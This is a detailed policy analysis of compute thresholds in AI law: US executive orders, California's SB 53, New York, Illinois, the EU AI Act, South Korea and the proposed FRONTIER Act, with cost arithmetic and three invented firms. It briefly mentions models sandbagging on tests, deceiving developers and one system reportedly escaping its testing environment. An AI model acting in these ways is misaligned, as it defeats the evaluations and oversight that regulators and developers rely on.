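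Heim and Koessler barely consider training cost as a rival to compute, treating it as something that compute already tracks. The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 used both measures, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute had cost more than $100 million. On its own, cost is an awkward measure. Two firms can pay very different amounts for the same training run because one negotiates a discount or uses its chips more efficiently. A fixed sum also buys more compute each year. If compute per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, $100 million buys ten times as much after seven years, so the compute threshold would rise without anyone deciding to raise it. That rise might happen to match the growth of the largest models, but it would reflect chip prices rather than what the models can do.

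European law already uses the **number of users** as a trigger. The Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For AI, user numbers are a good guide to the harm that accidents could cause, because a fault in a popular model affects more people, but they are a poor guide to the catastrophic risks in the laws discussed here. One skilled group could misuse a model that hardly anyone else uses, and thieves could take a model that has no users. The number of users is also unknown until after a model is released.

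**Test results** come closest to what lawmakers care about, and the objections to them are mostly practical. Small changes in a question's wording can change a model's answer a lot. A test can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one. Developers could choose favourable tests, and a model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. No one can test a model that hasn't been trained yet. The methods were also very new. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that the first paper on testing for dangerous abilities was about a year old. They concluded that regulators should use tests after a compute threshold had reduced the number of models to consider, and that direct estimates of risk were too immature to be the sole basis for any decision.

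In May 2023, Microsoft suggested that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today" for defining which models to regulate, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Microsoft also warned that the threshold was unlikely to last, because better algorithms would reduce the compute that models need.

### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

Both numbers are easiest to understand when compared with GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI estimated it at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23.

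In April 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that developers report training runs above 10^27 operations. His colleague Jeff Alstott proposed 10^26 to another subcommittee the same year. Such thresholds were meant to be above every model already in use, so that the rule would apply to the next generation. President Biden's order adopted 10^26 that October. That was roughly five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, and no known model had reached it. According to Heim and Koessler, there was still no official report of a model reaching it by July 2024.

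The order sets a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences because specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. One model had probably crossed that threshold by mid-2024. Heim and Koessler doubt whether a compute threshold makes sense for these models, since scaling laws are much less firmly established in biology than in language.

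The EU's negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in December 2023. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* infers from press reports that an earlier proposal may have been higher than 10^26. The lower threshold covered models already in use. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra were above it by outside estimates, and Inflection-2 was above it by its developer's official figure. GPT-3 was trained with about one-thirtieth of the threshold amount.

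Heim and Koessler describe setting a threshold as a choice between tiers. In 2024, a threshold of 10^26 operations or more was above the frontier and covered only models whose abilities nobody had yet seen. A threshold between 10^25 and 10^26 was at the frontier, where governments might want to verify developers' assurances about existing models. A threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 would have given a wide margin of safety but burdened many developers whose models later proved harmless. A few campaigners wanted a threshold that low and a halt to all development above 10^24. With a threshold of 10^23, the EU or the US would have been supervising more than 200 models by 2024, compared with two in 2017.

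Neither number marks a point at which models are known to become dangerous. Heim and Koessler acknowledge "high uncertainty" about how much risk goes with any amount of compute, and suggest lowering a threshold by a factor of about ten to allow for future improvements in post-training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that existing post-training methods can be worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. A government worried about what 10^26 operations could produce in 2023 might therefore have set its threshold anywhere between about 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. The EU's threshold falls in that range, though nothing suggests its negotiators reasoned this way.

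### The initial filter

Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a measure of risk is, the less burdensome and more easily reversible the duties it triggers should be. Because compute is a weak measure, they would require a developer that crosses a compute threshold only to notify the government, test the model, assess its risks, and perhaps take a few precautions such as protecting the weights from theft. The test results would then determine which further safeguards the developer needs. If they show that the model is fairly harmless, the developer should be able to drop the precautions.

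Other regulators use thresholds in a similar way. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses a contaminated site, it first checks whether the concentration of a pollutant exceeds a set level. A high reading doesn't prove that the site is harming anything, but the agency carries out a fuller study only if it finds one.

The EU's AI Act follows this pattern fairly closely. It only presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the most advanced capabilities, and the developer can present evidence that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. Executive Order 14110 mainly required developers to report their plans, test results and security measures. The argument gives much less support to a licensing rule based on compute alone. Heim and Koessler do allow stricter duties if a threshold is so high that it affects only a few rich firms, but that exception has more to do with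 what those firms can afford than with the danger of their models.

They would also leave compute out of most AI law entirely. A small model can infringe copyright, and a biased hiring tool does harm whatever its size, so rules on copyright and bias should apply to all models or to particular uses.

The argument for using compute as a first filter has held up better than confidence in compute as a measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, advised against using training compute alone, partly because it doesn't reflect how widely people adopt a model. The report concluded that compute thresholds, if lawmakers used them at all, would probably work best as a cheap first screen. *Beyond Training* (2026) largely agreed but stressed that the screen covers only the training stage.

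When compute is used only as a first screen, catching some harmless models is tolerable because their developers lose only some time and money. But a dangerous model below the threshold never gets a closer review. Heim and Koessler propose adding other measures as compute becomes less reliable, with test results to catch the most capable models and user numbers to catch the most popular. The AI Act already allows the Commission to consider the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users when it decides whether to designate a model below 10^25.

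## The first federal rule, its repeal and the voluntary review that followed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first American compute threshold, at 10^26 operations. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models and computing clusters developers should have to report, and to update the decision regularly. The threshold applied only until the Secretary had made that decision. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed keeping the same figure, but President Trump revoked the order before the department had finished its rule. Trump's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review for models with strong hacking abilities and contains no compute threshold.

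### Section 4.2 of the 2023 order

The reporting duties in section 4.2 concerned "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The definition's examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities met the definition even if it refused dangerous requests.

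The interim tests relied on computation instead. According to the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), the duties applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained primarily on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, if its machines stood in a single data centre and were linked at more than 100 gigabits a second.

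Reaching the cluster threshold would take about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips at their 16-bit speed, or roughly half as many at their 8-bit speed, and the order didn't specify which speed to use. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for a training run. The requirement applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster, so a cloud company that trained no models of its own still had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

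Model developers had to tell the government more, and keep telling it:

- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from physical attack and hacking;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency within the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: making biological weapons easier for non-state groups to obtain, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence "real or virtual events", and self-replication. A company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons therefore had no results on that subject to hand over.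 Section 4.2 did not require companies to publish their answers or wait for permission before training or releasing a model.

The order's provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies was based on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The provision's interim trigger was narrower because a training run had to both exceed 10^26 operations and take place on a cluster of the size described above.

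### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls and surveys defence suppliers, drafted a rule to put the reporting on a regular schedule. The text in the Federal Register (2024) would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Universities could count as companies. The process had five steps:

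1. A developer checks whether it is conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, or acquiring a large cluster, or plans to do either within six months.
2. If so, it emails the Bureau by the next quarterly date (15 January, April, July or October).
3. The Bureau sends questions, which the developer must answer within 30 days. They have to cover the three subjects in the order, plus other matters of safety, reliability or national security.
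4. If the answers are incomplete, the developer has 14 days to resubmit them. If they are complete but unclear, it has seven days to answer follow-up questions.
5. Once it has nothing more to report, the developer confirms this in each of the next seven quarters and can then stop writing.

A company planning to start a large run in September would have to mention it in its April email. If the Bureau sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would be due by 31 May, about three months before training began. The schedule worked less well for sudden decisions. A company that decided in late April to do a run could start it in May and not have to tell the Bureau until 15 July.

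The draft also tightened some definitions. It counted a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, which California's law leaves open, and included reinforcement learning from human feedback in training. For clusters, it raised the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the requirement that all machines be in one data centre. It also excluded sparsity, a chip feature that skips some multiplications by zero and can double the advertised speed. Biological models would get a separate survey.

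The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and described all of them as well-resourced technology companies. It could not rule out zero because the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that the paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or a little over eight weeks of one person's time. This seems small for a company that can afford a training run above the threshold, though the estimate presumably excludes the tests themselves.

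The Bureau expected the rule to cover more companies as the technology advanced, but noted that the Secretary could limit the increase by updating the thresholds. It also certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses, so it did not have to formally analyze the costs to them.

### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers to make sure American industry can supply the national defence. One provision lets the president require "any person" to provide reports that are "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act. The provision specifically covers studies of whether industry can support the national defence.

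The Bureau first argued that the military's suppliers, including makers of aircraft, missiles, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software, already used AI and could improve their products with dual-use foundation models. It said the government therefore needed to know how many American companies were building such models or had the hardware to do so. The government also needed test results and security details, the Bureau argued, because a model that behaves unpredictably, or that an enemy can tamper with, is of little use in a weapon. Finally, the Bureau said the government had to prepare defence suppliers for adversaries who might use these models, and therefore needed to know what dangerous abilities developers had found.

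Opponents of the order read the act as a law about supply. They argue that it lets the government find out whether industry can produce enough of what the military needs, but that a standing duty to report on the dangers of a commercial product is safety regulation, which only Congress can create. Documents from the Bureau of Industry and Security give this view some support. The Bureau said in its notice that most of its surveys cover employment, supply chains, finances and production, and that some include "a few non-standard questions". It also told the public that the information would be vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability", which sounds more like the aim of a safety regulator than of an industrial survey.

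On the wording alone, the Bureau probably had the better case. The act mentions industry studies as one use of the power but doesn't limit the power to them, and its definition of national defence includes homeland security. The argument is strongest for questions about clusters and planned training, which concern what industry can produce. It is weakest for the point about adversaries, since the same reasoning would let the Bureau demand safety tests from the maker of almost any product an enemy could misuse. Even under the broad reading, the department could only have demanded information, not stopped a training run. No court ruled on the question before the order was revoked.

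### What companies reported before the repeal

The department began collecting information before the rule was in place. On 26 January 2024, just inside the order's 90-day deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. In its September notice, the Bureau promised that companies with complete answers would only have to report changes, which confirms that it had received answers.

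The notice doesn't name the companies or describe their answers. The Defense Production Act treats such answers as confidential business information, which the government may publish only if the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. Since few if any models had crossed 10^26 operations, the answers probably dealt more with plans, clusters and security than with tests of models above the threshold. This is a guess based on the dates, which the public can't check.

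The quarterly reports never began. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024. Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day in office, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try the same approach.

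### The June 2026 order

For more than a year, the federal government had no replacement for the repealed rule, but some developers cooperated anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI had made models available for government testing before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposed a compulsory system. The administration changed its position after new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. In an early draft of the new order, the White House asked for 90 days of access before release. It dropped that draft after companies complained, and in the version Trump signed on 2 June it asked for about a month, as Defense One reported in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

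The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, applies to "covered frontier models", which are designated by capability. Government agencies develop classified tests of a model's cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to qualify. A small model with exceptional hacking skills could therefore qualify even when a model trained with 10^27 operations does not. Skill with biological weapons, which the 2023 order addressed, is not a factor in the designation.

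A developer that chooses to take part can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, chosen jointly with the government. That release may come before the public one. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. It cites no particular statute as its basis, and an article in Just Security argues that the administration would have needed one, or a new law from Congress, to make the review compulsory.

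Because the threshold is classified, developers can't look it up. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners and that the evaluations be reviewed by federally funded research centres, which take no money from the developers they would assess.

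### How the review has worked

The first test of the policy came on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, when the Commerce Department acted outside the review and placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. In response, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary, saying that Amazon's report of a way around the model's safeguards had apparently prompted it, without formal testing or an agreed threshold. A Harvard Law Review blog essay questions whether export law was a good fit. The department could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

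Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, making the review voluntary "in name only". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion.

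The two cases are good evidence that a developer would find it risky to refuse a government request. They are weaker evidence about the review itself, because both happened before officials had finished designing it. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects to the lack of public rules, court review and a role for Congress.

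Officials completed the framework by the 1 August deadline, and it was expected to resemble the evaluations already under way, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The White House briefed companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish the text, and only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that smaller developers objected. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that open-source developers had largely missed the preview and that a coalition from the left and right called for publication. Unlike a compute threshold, the secret framework leaves a small developer unsure whether its model would qualify or what it would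 be agreeing to.

The public also lost a source of test results. Officials told the Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*.

In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "police yourselves". The review framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

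## How current laws decide which developers are covered

The compute-threshold laws are public, unlike the criteria for the federal government's voluntary review. A developer can check whether they cover it using its training records and, in the United States, its financial accounts. The American laws classify developers, mostly by combining compute with financial criteria, whereas the EU's AI Act classifies models, regardless of how rich their developers are.

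### California's four tests

SB 53 applies four tests to developers. A developer that fails any of the first three has no duties under the law, and the fourth determines how extensive the duties are for the rest.

1. The model must be a foundation model, which in the law's wording also means that the developer designed it for general output.
2. Its training compute must exceed 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
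3. The developer must have trained the model or started to. The definition includes computing power that the developer "intends to use", so a firm planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer on the first day of training, when it has done almost none of the work.
4. For the heavier duties, the developer and its affiliates must together have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

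The revenue test counts income from any business, including the income of the developer's affiliates, which are companies that control it, companies it controls, and companies under the same owner. A research laboratory with no income of its own is therefore a large frontier developer if its parent company sells $2 billion of groceries a year. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a firm whose revenue rises from $450 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 doesn't become large until 2028. A fast-growing developer could release its most capable model before it counts as large.

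### How the bill changed in 2025

In early July 2025, SB 53 covered every developer of a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes this version of the bill. The committee then added a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. A firm with less revenue would have been exempt, however large its model.

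By September the revenue figure was $500 million. The same committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), attributes the changes to opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended, and Anthropic supported it.

The higher revenue threshold relieved firms with revenue between $100 million and $500 million of most of their duties. But the September version also created the lower tier, in which a developer that meets only the compute threshold must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents. The final law is therefore stricter than the committee's July amendments for a start-up with a very large model and almost no revenue, which those amendments would have exempted.

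Three other changes affected the law's reach:

- The July text covered all of a large developer's foundation models, although the developer could explain why it left some out. The September text covers only models that pass 10^26 operations themselves.
- The July text let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation. The September text leaves that to the legislature, with advice from the state's Department of Technology.
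- The number of deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 to more than 50, which widened the law slightly.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same tests as California's law, but the version the legislature passed in June 2025 included spending tests. A frontier model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, and a large developer had to have spent more than $100 million on compute in total. A model distilled from a frontier model could also count if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The amendments signed in March 2026 adopted California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties.

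Whether a law measures a developer's size by spending or by revenue matters most for firms funded mainly by investors. A start-up that has spent $1 billion on compute and has no revenue would have been a large developer under the New York bill of 2025, but it falls in the lower tier under the amended act.

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same compute and revenue figures as California and differs mainly in the duties, such as its outside audits.

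### The European Union

The AI Act puts a model in its systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the technology improves. Article 51 uses a fixed threshold as a proxy, presuming that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

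The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. Since the Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main run, a provider planning a run of 3 × 10^25 operations may have to notify before training begins.

A provider that disagrees with the label can submit arguments with its notification. It has to show that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, even though it exceeds the compute threshold. The word "exceptionally" suggests that few providers should expect to succeed. The Commission can reject arguments that it finds insufficiently substantiated, and the model then stays in the category. A plausible candidate for an exception would be a model that scores far below the leading ones and used a lot of compute because its developer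 trained it inefficiently.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as systemic, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel of independent experts. The act's list of factors includes a model's size, training data, test results, user numbers, types of input and output, and autonomy. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. Market impact is only one factor on the list, so a popular model doesn't automatically become systemic.

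A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation starting six months after the decision, but only for objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the category, whereas California's law leaves each developer to work out whether it is covered.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, imposes safety duties on AI systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold set by presidential decree. The decree uses the American figure of 10^26 operations. To be covered, a system must also meet the decree's conditions on how advanced it is and how seriously it could affect people's lives and rights.

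No Korean model is known to have come near the threshold. SK Telecom's A.X K1, one of the largest Korean models at the start of 2026, has 33 billion active parameters, and the company trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. The usual formula for training compute gives 6 × (33 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12), or about 2 × 10^24 operations, which is 2% of the threshold. For now, the duty could in practice apply only to foreign developers that operate in South Korea.

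### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from California's definition of a frontier model, then sorts developers into three tiers by both income and spending. Developers in each higher tier have all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports |
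| Large frontier developer | Over the preceding 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | A framework; a yearly audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the same period, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

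A developer must pass both financial tests to enter a tier. It checks them on the first day of every month and includes its affiliates' figures. Spending covers development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, so money spent on safety tests counts towards the threshold. The bill counts a long-lived asset, such as training chips, when the firm pays for it or incurs the cost, so the firm can't reduce the total through its accounting. The bill is less clear about a data centre that a firm uses for both training and serving customers, because only the amount "attributable" to development counts.

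A revenue threshold of $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, far below California's $500 million in one year, so the spending test will determine whether most developers are covered. But the revenue test still exempts a laboratory that has spent billions of investors' money and has no product, even though it may be training models as capable as anyone's.

The definition of affiliates also needs to be fixed. It covers companies linked "through an intermediary" and, read literally, leaves out a parent that owns the developer directly. California's law covers both direct and indirect control. The omission is probably a drafting error, but a parent with large revenues could try to use it to keep its developer from being covered.

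### What each tier would have to do

Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report when it released a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, its restrictions and any assessments of catastrophic risk made under the developer's framework. Only large developers must have a framework, so a smaller firm could apparently leave out the assessments.

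Frontier developers would also report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

The proposed FRONTIER Act defines incidents more broadly than California law does. It would count any loss of control of a frontier model, whereas California counts only those that cause death or injury. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), cosponsor Rep. Erin Houchin pointed to an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. If the escape hurt nobody, it would be reportable in California only under another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases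 catastrophic risk.

A large frontier developer would also have to publish a framework and follow it. In California a developer decides how demanding its framework is, but under the bill the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements. An independent auditor would check once a year whether the developer had substantially complied with the framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, although the developer would pay the auditor's fee. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, the developer would send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

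To develop or release a frontier model, large developers would also have to register by filing a yearly statement of who owns them and paying a fee. A firm that failed to file would owe $10,000 a day. The Under Secretary would publish the names of registered developers. Registration would resemble a licence, except that the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse a firm that files truthfully and pays.

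The top tier would face a harder question. An auditor checks whether a firm followed its plan, while the bill's independent verification organisations would judge whether the plan and the firm's safeguards were good enough. The organisation would report to the government and the developer at least every six months, and the sequence after each report would be:

1. Within 14 days, the developer tells the organisation what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections.
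2. Within seven days of that reply, the organisation gives its opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the opinion and the main findings to the Under Secretary, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The standard is whether a model's benefits outweigh its potential catastrophic harms, given how likely and how large each is. An assessor would have to compare, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of a mass-casualty attack. There is no accepted method for doing this, so two competent organisations could easily disagree about the same model.

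Under the bill, a developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an organisation, give it access or submit the required replies, but the bill doesn't expressly fine a developer for rejecting a recommendation. The Under Secretary could write rules that make some corrections compulsory. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

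The developer would have a year to meet this duty after the Under Secretary first licensed an organisation with room for a client. If no suitable organisation applied, the duty would never begin. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the market for these organisations.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary would be able to suspend a model from a frontier developer in any of the three tiers, either completely or only for particular users and purposes.

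A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close to allow this. Once the order was issued, the developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If both took the full time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired.

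Courts could not review the provisional order during that period, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. They could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Even if the Secretary's case were weak, a developer could therefore lose about six weeks of sales before a judge looked at the evidence. The bill gives the developer some protection, because the Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing and could not issue another provisional order on the same facts.

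Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years. By default, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. That would include small distilled models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, which the rest of the bill doesn't cover.

The procedure would be the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This might have prevented the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026, depending largely on the reason the department gave. An agency that restricted a model to keep it from a foreign government could argue that the clause didn't apply.

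### Effect on state laws

The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. It doesn't name the three state statutes that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists as targets. A state could argue that a law already in force imposes nothing "new", but the ban on enforcement would make little sense if it applied only to future laws.

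The ban would also protect anyone who builds or owns an AI model, while the bill would require reports only from developers above 10^26 operations. For disclosure and audits, this gap may be small because the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models. But the wording on incidents covers safety or security incidents involving any AI model. States would therefore probably be barred from requiring incident reports from developers at 10^25 operations, and no federal rule would replace those reports.

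States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children and control over what they buy. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue for the federal penalties. California would lose most of SB 53's duties but could help enforce similar federal ones, with fines that accumulate daily.

California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, a protection with no federal counterpart. The sponsors' June draft, the Great American AI Act, also had strong protections, and the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* objects that the new bill dropped them. Under the bill, employees could use the same confidential channel as the public but would have no new protection against being fired for it. California's protections might survive, because the bill's ban on state laws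 concerns disclosure by developers and doesn't mention their employees.

The June draft also covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on outside AI auditing, had concerns about that draft but called its successor the strongest AI safety proposal so far. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Purser cited the successor's auditing rules and its narrower effect on state laws. The institute's approval of the narrower ban on state laws carries more weight than its approval of the auditing rules, which an auditing institute could be expected to like.

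The bill, H.R. 9925, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan, and is still pending in the House.

### Three invented firms

Alder, a rich laboratory, trained its latest model with 5 × 10^26 operations and had $12 billion of revenue last year. Over the past three years it earned $20 billion and spent $30 billion on AI development.

Birch is a start-up with one model, which it trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Investors have paid for almost everything. Over three years it spent $3 billion on AI development and earned $30 million.

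Cedar, a software company, had $900 million in revenue last year. It downloaded a model that another firm had trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^24. It has spent $300 million on AI development in three years.

| Regime | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Probably not covered |
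| EU AI Act | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Not a new provider |
| South Korea | Passes the compute test | Passes the compute test | Depends on whose compute counts |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Very large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Probably not covered |

The results for Alder are the same on any reading. Birch's treatment varies the most. In Europe, it has the same duties as Alder if it offers its model there, despite having a tiny fraction of Alder's revenue. In the United States, it is in the lowest tier everywhere. Its spending is three times the federal bill's $1 billion threshold, but its revenue is $20 million below the bill's revenue threshold.

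Birch's status under the federal bill could change quickly. If it started selling access to its model for $5 million a month, and little of its earlier revenue dropped out of the 36-month period, its total would reach about $55 million after five months. It would become a large frontier developer on the first day of the sixth month. Once the bill's first year had passed, it would have 90 days to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register. In California it would stay in the lower tier until it had earned more than $500 million in a calendar year, which would require average monthly sales more than eight times as high.

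Whether Cedar is covered depends on whose compute counts. In the EU, Cedar would become the provider of a new model only if it used more than a third of the original model's compute. That limit is 10^26 operations, and Cedar has used 2% of it, or 2 × 10^24. If Cedar didn't know the original figure, the limit would instead be about 3.3 × 10^24, and Cedar would still be below it.

The model exceeds the US threshold of 10^26, so coverage depends on whether Cedar "trained" it. California's law refers to the developer's own computing power, which suggests counting only Cedar's 2 × 10^24. The federal bill omits that reference and covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. Cedar still has the better argument that the bill doesn't cover it, but that argument is slightly weaker than the one it has under California's law.

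Losing the argument would be worse for Cedar in California than under the federal bill. Cedar's revenue is above $500 million, so in California it would fall into the heavier tier and need a framework for a model that another firm built and Cedar fine-tuned. Under the federal bill, its $300 million of AI spending would keep it in the lowest tier.

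## Why so few firms cross the line

Few real companies are in the position of Alder or Birch, because a training run of 10^26 operations costs well over $100 million and the organisation needed to carry it out costs far more. Most of the firms that owe California's heavier duties are among five American developers that together use over a third of the world's AI chips.

### What one run costs

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second at 40% utilisation. The number of chip-hours for a run at the American threshold follows from that:

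10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

A developer with 100,000 H100s would finish in 694 hours, or about 29 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $139 million.

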